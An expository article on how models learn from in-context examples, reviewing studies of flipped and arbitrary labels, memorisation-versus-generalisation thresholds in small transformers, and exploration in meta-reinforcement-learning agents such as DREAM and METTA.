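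A good score with random labels shows that recognition is enough for a task. It doesn't show that a model can't learn, because random labels contain no rule to learn, but flipped labels do contain one. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 examples per class and scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flip perfectly would score 0%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models barely changed their answers. Models trained further to follow written instructions (instruction tuning) learned arbitrary labels better than their base versions but followed flipped ones less. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*,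 also found that models usually performed significantly worse on flipped labels than on normal ones.

The terms "task recognition" and "task learning" became common in this literature through Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They define recognition as the case in which the pairing of inputs and labels makes no difference:

p(y | x*, input–label pairs) = p(y | x*, inputs, labels).

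On the right-hand side, the model has the same example inputs and labels but is not told which label belongs to which input. Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer, while accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with normal ones. Pan, Gao and colleagues concluded that even small models can recognise tasks, while task learning appears only in large ones.

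Their definition of recognition is narrower than the one used for the coins. In the two tasks where dogs and cats swap labels, a model that had stored both labellings would need the pairing to tell which one applied. It would therefore violate the equation, even though it was only recognising a known task. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, narrow the term further, to recognising the set of possible labels. Results reported as "task learning" under these definitions may therefore include some recognition in the broader sense.

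### What newer studies find

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that models take the list of possible answers from the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, replicated the small effect of random labels in base models of up to 8 billion parameters, then tested prompts in which all eight examples had the same label. When the other label was correct, accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models, compared with 51% to 86% for prompts with balanced labels. In the largest model, accuracy was still only 42% when one of the eight examples had the other label.

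A model that learns from examples could reasonably predict the same label every time after seeing eight identical labels, so this result alone does not point to recognition. A second test by Liu is harder to explain as learning from the examples. The labels were a mixture of nonsense words and the examples contained no usable rule, yet four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct ordinary word.

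In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that examples in the prompt cannot reverse the meaning of labels at this scale, but the detailed figures are less clear-cut. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the flip in 51.6% of its answers on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. The paper emphasises an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this is not evidence, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. The prompts also told the model to classify the sentiment of the review, so an answer that went against the examples still followed the instruction. The effect of the flip grew with the number of examples, up to the maximum of eight.

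Other small models have followed flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that transformers, state space models and hybrids of the two all improved with flipped examples on tasks such as detecting hate speech, including two models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Whether models follow flipped labels also depends on the task. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. They struggled severely with prompting alone, but did much better after additional training on prompts with examples.

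Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer a way to reconcile these results by measuring how strongly a model leans each way. They gave the open Qwen3 models 12 examples of simple distinctions, such as animals and food or English and Spanish. For each prompt, they measured the margin, the natural logarithm of the odds by which the model preferred the label that the examples indicated. With normal labels, the examples and the meanings of the words agree, so

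margin = R + P,

where R is the part that follows the examples and P the part that follows the meanings. With swapped labels the two conflict, and the margin is R − P. Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Qwen3 base model | Margin, normal labels | Margin, swapped labels | R (examples) | P (meanings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
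| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

When labels are swapped, the influences of the examples and the word meanings cancel out in the smallest model, so it favours neither label. In the largest, the odds favour the examples by almost three to one. Both influences grow with model size, but that of the examples (R) grows faster. A test that counts only which label wins can make this look like a new ability, although the examples already had about as much influence as the meanings in the smallest model. Instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 in the 4-billion-parameter model, leaving their ratio almost unchanged, so that model still partly follows the meanings of the words.

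A model can follow examples without learning a rule from them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested newer models on images that contradict what the models had learned to expect. With 16 examples, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply on these images but barely changed on ordinary ones. The models may have learned something new from the examples, or they may only have recognised that the task was to report what the picture shows, which they already knew how to do.

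Arbitrary labels raise a similar problem. A model that learns from a prompt to answer "foo" for pleasant sentences has learned a new name, but it could already tell pleasant sentences from unpleasant ones. Pan, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models may map patterns in the examples to concepts from their training, and that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026) still described what models learn from labelled examples as unclear. It also points out that copying the labels of the most similar examples can be enough to classify a text without any language model.

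The flipped-label figures from Gao and Gao and from Krishna Kumar come from open models of at most 12 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *CL-bench* (2026) tested larger models on a harder kind of learning, using 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn new knowledge from a supplied text. The best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. That score is several model generations old, and a model can also fail these tasks by misreading the text or reasoning badly about it.

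## Why training settles on one solution or the other

A network that trains on a fixed set of tasks can usually reach the lowest training loss by storing them, as the coin example showed on a small scale. But networks that train on enough tasks often learn a general rule, and some later lose it. The outcome depends on the number of tasks and on how low a loss each solution reaches, how much capacity it needs and how fast it forms.

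Researchers in this area use "memorising" for both complete memorisation and task recognition, and call a solution "generalising" if it works on new tasks. In most of the experiments below, the memorising network uses its support set only to identify a stored task.

### Four strategies for predicting a Markov chain

The most detailed case is the Markov-chain experiment by Gibson and colleagues. They drew K chains at random before training and kept them fixed. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. Every training sequence came from one of these chains, and a small transformer had to predict each state from the ones before it. The sequence so far is the support set, the current state is the query, and K is the number of tasks. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention block, which gathers information from earlier positions, and a feedforward block,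 which processes each position separately.

Gibson and colleagues compared the network's predictions with four ideal strategies.

| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predict each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predict from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence |
| Memorising | Identify the stored chain from the frequencies, then use its table | Identify the stored chain from the transitions, then use its table |

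The right-hand column lists the optimal strategies, which are generalising from transitions for new chains and memorising with transitions for the training chains.

Every network began by predicting from state frequencies, and the number of training chains, K, determined what happened next. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them, identifying each chain from its state frequencies at first and then gradually from its transitions, and it did not generalise to new chains. With more than about 94, it abruptly began to generalise from transitions and predicted new chains about as well as possible. If K was below roughly 7,000, however, the network drifted into memorising with more training, and its predictions for new chains got worse. Above roughly 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the ability to generalise to last.

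### A race between two circuits

The lower threshold, at 94 chains, depends on learning speed. To generalise from transitions, the network needs two attention layers that work together. One attaches a record of the previous state to each state. The other finds the earlier positions whose record matches the current state and reads off which states appeared there. Neither layer helps much alone because the gain is, to a first approximation, proportional to the product of their strengths. If both start at 0.01, the gain is about 0.0001, and training has almost no slope to follow. Gibson and colleagues show that slight statistical biases in the sequences still point the slope in the right direction. The circuit therefore forms after a long wait, with a sudden drop in the loss, and the length of the wait does not depend on K.

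Memorising does take longer as K grows, probably in part because each chain turns up less often. Whichever circuit gets ahead then holds the other back. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture,

p = ϑ p_gen + (1 − ϑ) p_mem,

where p_gen and p_mem are the probabilities from the generalising and memorising circuits. Training raises ϑ when the generalising circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability, and lowers it otherwise. The same ϑ also scales the learning signal that reaches the generalising circuit. If memorising takes an early lead and ϑ falls to 0.1, the generalising circuit receives only a tenth of its signal and may never form.

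Two interventions by Gibson and colleagues support this explanation. The first slowed learning of the generalising circuit by scaling down the gradient for attention to the previous state, without changing what the network computes. This roughly doubled the threshold. The second sped up memorising by feeding the true identity of the chain into the last feedforward block, which raised the threshold about tenfold. It resembles the sine-wave experiment of Yin and colleagues, who added a code for the task to every input. If the effect is similar there, a meta-learner whose inputs reveal the task would need many more training tasks to learn to adapt rather than memorise.

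Near the threshold, which solution a network learns depends on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the generalising circuit fairly early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps, with few in between. Kirsch and colleagues had seen the same kind of split with transformed digits.

### Limited storage

However slowly the network memorises, memorisation should eventually replace generalisation if it reaches a lower loss and the network has room for all the chains. Gibson and colleagues therefore attribute the upper threshold to the network's limited storage capacity. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so a table of 94 chains contains about 8,500 numbers, and a table of 7,000 contains 630,000.

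To find the bottleneck, they built a minimal version of the memorising circuit. One part condenses the sequence into a summary vector, and another predicts from that summary and the current state. Adding a layer to the part that builds the summary barely changed the threshold, while removing one from the part that decodes it cut the threshold by a factor of ten. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the summary until it reached about 100 numbers, enough to hold a whole transition table. The main difficulty therefore seems to be recalling a chain's probabilities, since telling the chains apart is comparatively easy.

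The minimal circuit could also generalise. When the summary was long enough and there were enough training chains, it learned to store the observed transitions in the summary and use them to predict new chains. With few training chains, it memorised those chains instead, even when the summary had room for the whole transition table.

### How long generalisation lasts

Between the two thresholds, generalisation is transient. Gibson and colleagues measured the window from the moment the network starts to generalise from transitions until its training loss drops below the best that this strategy can achieve, which is possible only by memorising. The length of the window follows a power law,

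Δτ ∝ (K₂ − K)^(−γ),

where K₂ ≈ 7,000 is the upper threshold and γ ≈ 2. Near the threshold, halving the distance to it makes the window four times as long. The step from 6,000 to 6,500 chains does this, and at 6,900 chains the window would be 100 times as long as at 6,000.

The value of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that a network will never memorise, and the training loss was still falling slowly. A separate estimate, based on the shrinking share of chains that the networks memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000.

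Stopping at the right time can therefore matter as much as the design of the tasks. A network tested inside the window adapts well to new tasks but may fail after more training. In the Omniglot experiments, MAML's accuracy on new characters also rose and then fell, although nobody has traced this to the same cause.

### Earlier thresholds in regression and classification

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in linear regression. Each task is a list w of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the answer to an input x is w·x plus noise. They trained a transformer on M fixed tasks, with up to 16 examples in each prompt.

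The advantage of this design is that both ideal solutions have exact formulas. On the training tasks, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored lists,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. On new tasks, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard method that fits a line while keeping its coefficients small:

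ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X and y hold the inputs and answers of the examples, and I is the identity matrix. The formula contains no stored task.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the memorising formula. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks pushed the transformer towards memorising. Above that threshold, the extra sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

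A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the larger transformer had no effect. Weight decay lowered the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of w from 8 to 16 and again to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. This increase is modest compared with the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible lists, which is exponential in their length.

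Capacity affects these results, but Nguyen and Reddy (2024) showed in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that a threshold can arise even when the network has enough capacity. They gave each of K items a permanent random label. Each sequence showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one item as a query, and the model had to predict its label. The model could copy the label from the sequence, or it could memorise all K labels and answer from the query alone.

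In separate tests, the network's feedforward part was able to memorise as many as 50,000 labels, so storage was not the limit. The time it needed grew as K^0.7. The time needed to learn copying grew in proportion to the sequence length N and did not depend on K. The two are equal when

K ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43,

and the experiments gave an exponent of 1.41. Doubling the length of the sequences thus raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. At the standard length of 100, the threshold was around 10,000 items.

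In this experiment, copying faded only if Nguyen and Reddy penalised large weights in the attention head more heavily than those in the feedforward part. This is probably because the label in the sequence is always correct, so a network that copies well would improve little by memorising. With the Markov chains, however, memorising keeps its advantage on short sequences.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides further evidence that the training data affect how long in-context learning lasts. It describes in-context learning and a strategy that relies on the weights as both competing and cooperating during training. When the experimenters made the example in the context match the query, the weight-based strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

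### Models with exact solutions

Several groups have simplified the transformer until they could solve it mathematically. The usual simplification is linear attention, which drops the step that normalises the attention weights. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, use a single layer of it for regression. The prediction is then linear in the trainable weights θ, so the whole course of training has a formula:

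θ(t) = e^(−At) θ(0) + A⁻¹ (I − e^(−At)) b.

The matrix A and the vector b come from the training data. The weights settle along each eigenvector of A at a rate given by the corresponding eigenvalue.

With inputs of ten numbers and ten training tasks, the training loss fell almost to zero while the loss on new tasks rose. With 100 training tasks, both fell. Bai and Huang work with finite sizes and note that the change from one behaviour to the other is not a phase transition in the strict sense. Their model is also trained on only one sequence per task, so the number of tasks and the amount of data increase together. The failure with ten tasks could therefore be ordinary overfitting, in which 110 weights fit ten examples.

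Adding training tasks can help or hurt, depending on how well they match the test tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derived the exact error of a linear-attention model for very large problems in which training and test tasks vary in different ways. The error fell as the number of training tasks grew if the two were well matched, but could rise if they were badly matched, because the model became more specialised in the wrong kind of task. The paper's measure of mismatch also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed.

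Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention cannot express the memorising formula, so linear attention models cannot generalise first and memorise later. They instead analysed kernel regression, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. They broke the memorising formula into polynomial terms of increasing degree. The degree-one terms predict from the average training task. The degree-three terms estimate the task from the examples and come close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms pull the estimate towards the nearest stored task. Kernel regression learns the terms in this order as training data increases, so on this account a model generalises because it has not finished fitting the memorising solution.

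The theory predicts that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. The low-degree terms depend on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and the higher-degree terms depend on finer details of their distribution. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so training tasks that closely resemble one should give the network little to memorise with. Turnbull and Simon chose only four tasks in three dimensions, with the right mean and covariance. A network with fixed random features learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion training samples.

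They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks. When they adjusted the tasks to remove kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how common extreme values are, the transformers kept generalising throughout training. Transformers trained on ordinary random tasks with the same mean and covariance eventually memorised them. Partly removing the kurtosis delayed memorisation.

### Trading loss against complexity

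A more general explanation is that training balances how well a solution fits the data against how complex it is. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that neither factor alone explains why the general rule, which is simpler but less accurate, appears and later disappears. They propose that the balance shifts from simplicity to accuracy during training. To check this, they estimated the complexity of their networks from how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

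Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made the trade-off quantitative. They treated a network's output as a weighted average of an ideal memorising predictor and an ideal generalising one. The log-odds of the memorising predictor's weight are

γ n^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where n is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and stored data as far as possible. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔC, came from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

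Early in training n is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later the loss term catches up. The switch comes when the two are equal, at

n* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks raises ΔC, because there is more to store, and lowers ΔL, because the memorising and generalising predictors become more alike. If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so additional tasks that double ΔC and halve ΔL make the switch come 16 times later.

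With three fitted constants, the formula closely matched transformers on regression, classification and an urn problem much like the coin example. It also correctly predicted that the time until the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two observed switches departed from the predicted curve.

This account leads to a disagreement about the upper threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that training their small transformer four times longer did not change its threshold, and concluded that networks above it approach ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks moved slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. An ability that seems permanent may therefore fade after much longer training. The storage limit proposed by Gibson and colleagues would make the ability permanent, but their estimate also relies on extrapolation.

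### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The accounts agree that, for a finite set of tasks, memorising gives a lower training loss than learning a general rule. They also agree that as the number of tasks grows, this advantage shrinks and memorising becomes more demanding, while a general rule stays about as demanding as before. They disagree about whether the relevant demand is for time, storage or complexity. Gibson and colleagues combine time and storage, with time setting the lower threshold and storage the upper one.

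The results of their interventions are hard to explain by loss and complexity alone. Slowing one circuit's gradient doubled the threshold, even though it left the loss and complexity of both ideal predictors unchanged. Wurgaft and colleagues could refit their constants to match the new threshold, but their formula would not have predicted it. The formula also doesn't explain why networks with identical settings split into two groups near the threshold, whereas a race between circuits does.

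Turnbull and Simon's results are hard to explain by the number of tasks alone, since all their transformers trained on 256. The two researchers also argue that transience does not require competing circuits, because it occurs in models that cannot form new ones. Circuits may still compete in transformers, where Gibson and colleagues identified separate circuits and changed the outcome by slowing one. The polynomial theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave other tasks to future work.

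### Is memorising the simpler solution?

Shortcuts are usually thought to be simpler than the intended rule. Detecting grass is easier than recognising a cow from any angle, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. This suggests that a meta-learner memorises because memorising is easy.

Yin and colleagues argue the opposite, that a memorising meta-learner should be more complex than an adapting one because it holds more information in its weights. A memorising model ignores the support set, so its weights have to contain all the information it needs for every task, whereas an adapting model can get that information from the support set. They therefore proposed discouraging memorisation by penalising information in the weights.

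The phase studies mostly support Yin and colleagues on complexity. The generalising predictor compresses to a smaller size, and in regression it is approximately the low-degree part of the memorising one. But complexity does not determine which solution forms first. With fewer than 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues' transformer learned to identify and recall the chains before it formed a circuit that stores none of them. The general rule has a shorter description, but it is slow to find because its two halves help only in combination.

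The amount of extra information also depends on the tasks. In the sine-wave experiment, memorising meant storing 20 amplitudes and reading a code that identified the right one. This requires little more information than the general rule, and is much easier to discover than a way to infer the amplitude from examples. Memorising can be an easy shortcut when there are few tasks and the input reveals which one it is. With thousands of tasks, it becomes more complex than the general rule and usually slower to learn.

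The reverse order occurs in grokking, where a transformer learning modular arithmetic memorises its training examples first and finds a general rule much later. Carroll and colleagues treat this as the reverse of transient generalisation. An important difference is that the general rule for arithmetic fits the training data perfectly, so a network that has found it cannot lower its loss by returning to memorised answers.

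### From toy tasks to large models

The thresholds vary widely, even among small networks.

| Study | Kind of task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 94 to appear, roughly 7,000 to last |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelled items | About 10,000 |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Transformed digits | At least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues, small network | Linear regression | 2,048 to 4,096 |
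| Raventós and colleagues, larger network | Linear regression | 16,384 to 32,768 |

None of these numbers applies directly to a language model. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Nguyen and Reddy add that large models may contain many circuits, and that memorising and generalising often can't be clearly distinguished in natural tasks.

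These experiments also made every training task equally common, whereas in text a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Nguyen and Reddy argue that when frequencies fall off slowly enough with rank, rare items account for most of the loss. Since the network never memorises those items, it still benefits from reading the context. A language model could then memorise common tasks and adapt to rare ones, with no single threshold for the whole model.

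The effect of model size is also uncertain. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more when the number of tasks was fixed. But in the Qwen3 language models, as size increased, the influence of the examples in the prompt grew faster than the influence of the words' usual meanings. These results need not conflict, because text probably contains far more tasks than the toy datasets, and following examples differs from learning a new task.

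The toy experiments are a closer match for meta-learners that train on a modest number of known tasks, such as patients. Raventós and colleagues found that when the number of tasks was below the threshold, more data from the same tasks made the network worse at new ones. If this carries over, a prescription system trained on a few hundred patients could get worse at treating new patients as it trained on more visits from the original patients.

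## Agents that must find out their task by acting

In meta-reinforcement learning, the model has to gather the support set itself, whereas the experimenters supply it in the experiments described so far. The model is an agent, such as a robot controller, that acts in an environment and receives rewards. Each task is an environment with its own rewards or rules. When the agent faces a new task, it has to try things out, and the record of what it did and what happened serves as the support set.

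Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, give the example of a robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first gets an exploration episode, a limited period in which it can look for the ingredients, and then exploitation episodes, in which it has to cook. Training maximises the average over tasks of

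V(τ; μ),

the total reward in the exploitation episodes. Here μ is the task and τ is the record of everything the agent saw, did and received while exploring.

An agent that must find out its task by acting can ignore its evidence, as in complete memorisation, but unlike a few-shot classifier, it can also fail to collect any evidence worth using. The first failure encourages the second, because an agent that can do without evidence gains nothing by looking for it and may even lose reward. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) counts the reward earned during adaptation as part of the score. Under that rule, an agent that can identify the task immediately loses reward with every step it spends exploring, so it learns not to explore.

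### When the observation gives the task away

Finn illustrates the problem with a robot arm in *The Peculiar Optimization and Regularization Challenges in Multi-Task Learning and Meta-Learning*. The training tasks include closing a drawer, hammering and stacking, and the new task is closing a box. If someone tells the robot its goal, it can ignore its earlier attempts. The command "close drawer" identifies a training task, so the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) can store one behaviour for each command. A policy that does this has no behaviour stored for "close box" and no practice in learning from attempts.

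The example comes from *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, designed for both multi-task training and meta-learning. In multi-task training, the agent typically receives a code for the current task and is tested on the same tasks it trained on, whereas in meta-learning it receives no code. The simplest meta-learning mode, ML1, varies only the goal position within one kind of task and replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros, so the agent must find the goal by trial and error. The harder modes, ML10 and ML45, train on 10 or 45 kinds of task and test on five others.

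Even without the code, a model may be able to identify the task from the scene. Yu and colleagues pointed out that if objects were always in the same places, a model could memorise that an object at one location is a door and an object at another is a drawer. They therefore randomised the positions of objects and goals, so that closing a drawer and pushing a block can sometimes look almost the same. They also warned that camera images would need special care, because a model that can infer the task from the image will memorise the training tasks.

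Even without images, an agent can immediately tell tasks with one object from tasks with two, because the benchmark fills the missing object's coordinates with zeros. Researchers also differ in how much they hide from the agent. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as visible in multi-task training but not in meta-learning, whereas *MATE* (2026) withholds the task's identity on ML10 but leaves information about the goal in the observation.

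Yu and colleagues tested three meta-learners: MAML; RL², a recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes; and PEARL, which condenses its experience into an estimate of the task. The figures are each method's highest success rates, averaged over tasks.

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
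| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13% | 14.5% | 22% |

On ML45, RL² did about twice as well on the training tasks as on new ones. The new tasks do not seem to be much harder, since MAML did about equally well on both sets. Much of what RL² learned about the training tasks therefore did not transfer, but these scores are not enough to tell whether it had memorized the tasks or learned a way of adapting that suited only them. Comparing the scores with those in later papers is also risky, because McLean and colleagues found that the benchmark had changed several times without documentation, and that one change replaced all of its reward functions.

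### Task identity as something to predict

Task identity can help if the agent has to predict it and never receives it as an input. Humplik and colleagues added a belief network that learns to predict a description of the task, such as the location of the goal, from the agent's history. The designers can supply this description during training because they made the tasks, and it isn't needed at test time. The policy receives the current state and the belief network's internal summary, so information about the task can reach it only through the agent's experience. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the task description privileged information, and describes task inference as an attempt to turn meta-learning into the easier multi-task problem.

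The ideal belief follows the same logic as the coin recogniser, with steps of experience in place of flips. If w is the task, s a state, a an action and r a reward, then

p(w | τ) ∝ p(w) · p₀(s₀ | w) · Πₜ P(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, w).

The term p₀(s₀ | w) is the probability that task w starts with the observation s₀. If only one training task could have produced the first observation, this term is zero for all the others. The observation then leaks the task's identity, and the belief is certain before the agent acts.

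In four simulated environments, including one where a robot had to find an unmarked target on a semicircle, the agent with a belief network beat every agent trained without task information. On a similar navigation task, it swept along the semicircle without returning to places it had already checked. PEARL guessed one target per episode and went straight to it, so it took much longer to find the actual target.

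In a harder environment, Numpad, a rolling robot had to visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a hidden order. Humplik and colleagues trained the agent on 90% of the 704 possible orders. In every order, each tile is next to the previous one, and the agent's beliefs reflected this. After finding the first two tiles, it expected the third to be among the neighbours of the second. But it did worse on new orders than on training ones.

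Having the belief network predict the order itself worked better than having it predict the training task's index number. This is probably because a new order consists of familiar parts, while the index number of one task has no meaning for another.

### Learning what is worth finding out

Predicting the task does not by itself teach an agent to explore. Liu and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in agents that learn exploration from the final reward alone. For example, a robot chef has no incentive to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, but it cannot learn to cook until it finds them. Early in training, even a thorough search leads to a bad meal, so the robot learns that searching is useless.

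Their method, DREAM, avoids this by training the two skills separately, with a unique code μ for each training task. An encoder turns the code into a summary z, and the exploitation policy acts on z and the current state. The robot chef can thus learn to cook before it can search, because the code tells it where everything is. The encoder and this policy maximise

E[V(z; μ)] − λ I(z; μ).

The first term is the average reward. The second is an information bottleneck, which penalises the information z contains about the code, with strength λ. Together they favour a summary that keeps what the policy needs to get reward, such as the location of the ingredients, and drops the rest, such as the colour of the walls.

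The exploration policy then learns to recover z without the code. A decoder q estimates z from the exploration record so far, and the agent's reward for each step is the improvement in that estimate,

log q(z | τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τₜ) − c,

where c is a small charge for taking a step. This reward does not depend on how well the agent can cook. At test time there is no useful code, so the decoder's estimate of z takes its place. To prepare the exploitation policy for this, DREAM trains it on the decoder's estimate in every other episode.

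One of the experiments shows why the bottleneck matters. In a small grid world, four coloured buses led to the four possible goals, and four grey buses led to places that were never useful. Within each set, which bus went where varied between tasks. Each set has 4! = 24 arrangements, so the code carries log₂(576) ≈ 9.2 bits, of which only log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 concern the coloured buses. With an ideal decoder, the first ride on a coloured bus reveals 2 bits, the second about 1.6, the third 1 and the fourth none, because only one destination is left. DREAM learned to ride three of the four coloured buses and ignore the grey ones. Without the bottleneck, the agent also earned exploration reward for riding grey buses, and it ran out of time before it had tried all the useful ones.

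The agent in this experiment could see its goal, but the goal did not identify the task. It showed where to go, but not which bus went there. A visible goal is therefore a problem only when it determines what the agent should do.

DREAM was the only method to learn near-optimal behaviour in all the main experiments, and its returns were 90% higher overall than the earlier methods' returns. In a cooking task with three fridges and four possible ingredients in each, it did about as well in a kitchen it had not trained on as in the others. In a three-dimensional room, only DREAM learned to walk round a barrier and read a sign naming the colour of the correct object.

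A competing method, IMPORT, shows how the same codes can do harm. During training it also alternated between acting on the code and acting on its history, but it had no separate reward for exploring. In the cooking task it succeeded only when it received the code, and it did worse than a similar method that never used codes.

These experiments provide more evidence about exploration than about new kinds of task. Liu and colleagues held out only one of the 64 kitchens, a new combination of familiar contents, and the room with the sign had only three versions. Their proof that DREAM can match a policy that always has the code assumes enough training tasks, sufficiently flexible networks and a long enough exploration episode. In the terms of the coin example, DREAM may be an excellent recogniser that has also learned to collect the evidence it needs.

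### A fixed habit in Alchemy

An agent that has learned a family of tasks should also use the rules that all the tasks share. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a video game, *Alchemy*, to test for this. The player makes stones more valuable by dipping them in coloured potions. The potions' effects stay the same through the ten rounds of one game but change from game to game, with 167,424 possible "chemistries". Some rules hold in every game. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has tried one can predict what the other will do.

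Wang and colleagues compared two strong agents of the time with two reference players. An ideal player, which kept track of every chemistry still possible, averaged 284.4 points. A player that picked potions at random until a stone reached its highest value averaged 145.7. The two trained agents scored 156.2 and 140.2, so even the better one's gain over random play was less than a tenth of the ideal player's.

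The better agent's behaviour also looked like the random player's. It used as many potions in the last round as in the first, whereas the ideal player needed fewer as it learned. A model that ignored the opposite pairs fitted its choices better than one that used them. The agent's own actions had revealed nearly everything about the chemistry, so lack of evidence was not the cause. It did no better in a simplified version without images or movement, so poor vision and clumsy control cannot be the whole explanation. The agent had apparently learned one habit that worked moderately well in every game.

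Wang and colleagues then gave the agent a full description of the chemistry in the simplified version. Its score rose almost to the ideal, so it could use the information. It also became less effective at narrowing down the chemistry through its own actions. This is sensible when the agent already has the answer, and we would expect the same of a robot that is told its goal.

Training the agent on extra prediction tasks also helped. In the simplified game, this brought the score close to the ideal without giving the agent more information at test time. However, counting the visible stones and potions helped more than predicting the chemistry, so the benefit may have come mainly from a better internal representation of the scene.

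### METTA and new families of tasks

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) present an agent that has two kinds of memory and does much better on unfamiliar tasks. Within an episode, a small network keeps training on the agent's experience as it arrives, even at test time. When the episode ends, the agent stores a summary, and in later episodes it can look up the most relevant summaries.

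METTA reached a success rate of over 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of other methods in the same tests. This is progress on tasks outside the training set, but it is weaker evidence that METTA can discover a goal, because all the methods could see the goal's coordinates in both modes. Only ML1 hid them. Najar and colleagues note that adapting on ML10 mainly means identifying the family of tasks.

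They tested this by switching off the training within episodes. This made little difference on ML10. On an ML1 task where the robot had to push an object to a hidden goal, success in the first episode dropped sharply and was still below the full agent's after 25 episodes. Performance also fell steeply in PointMaze, a maze where the agent gets a reward only when it reaches an unmarked goal.

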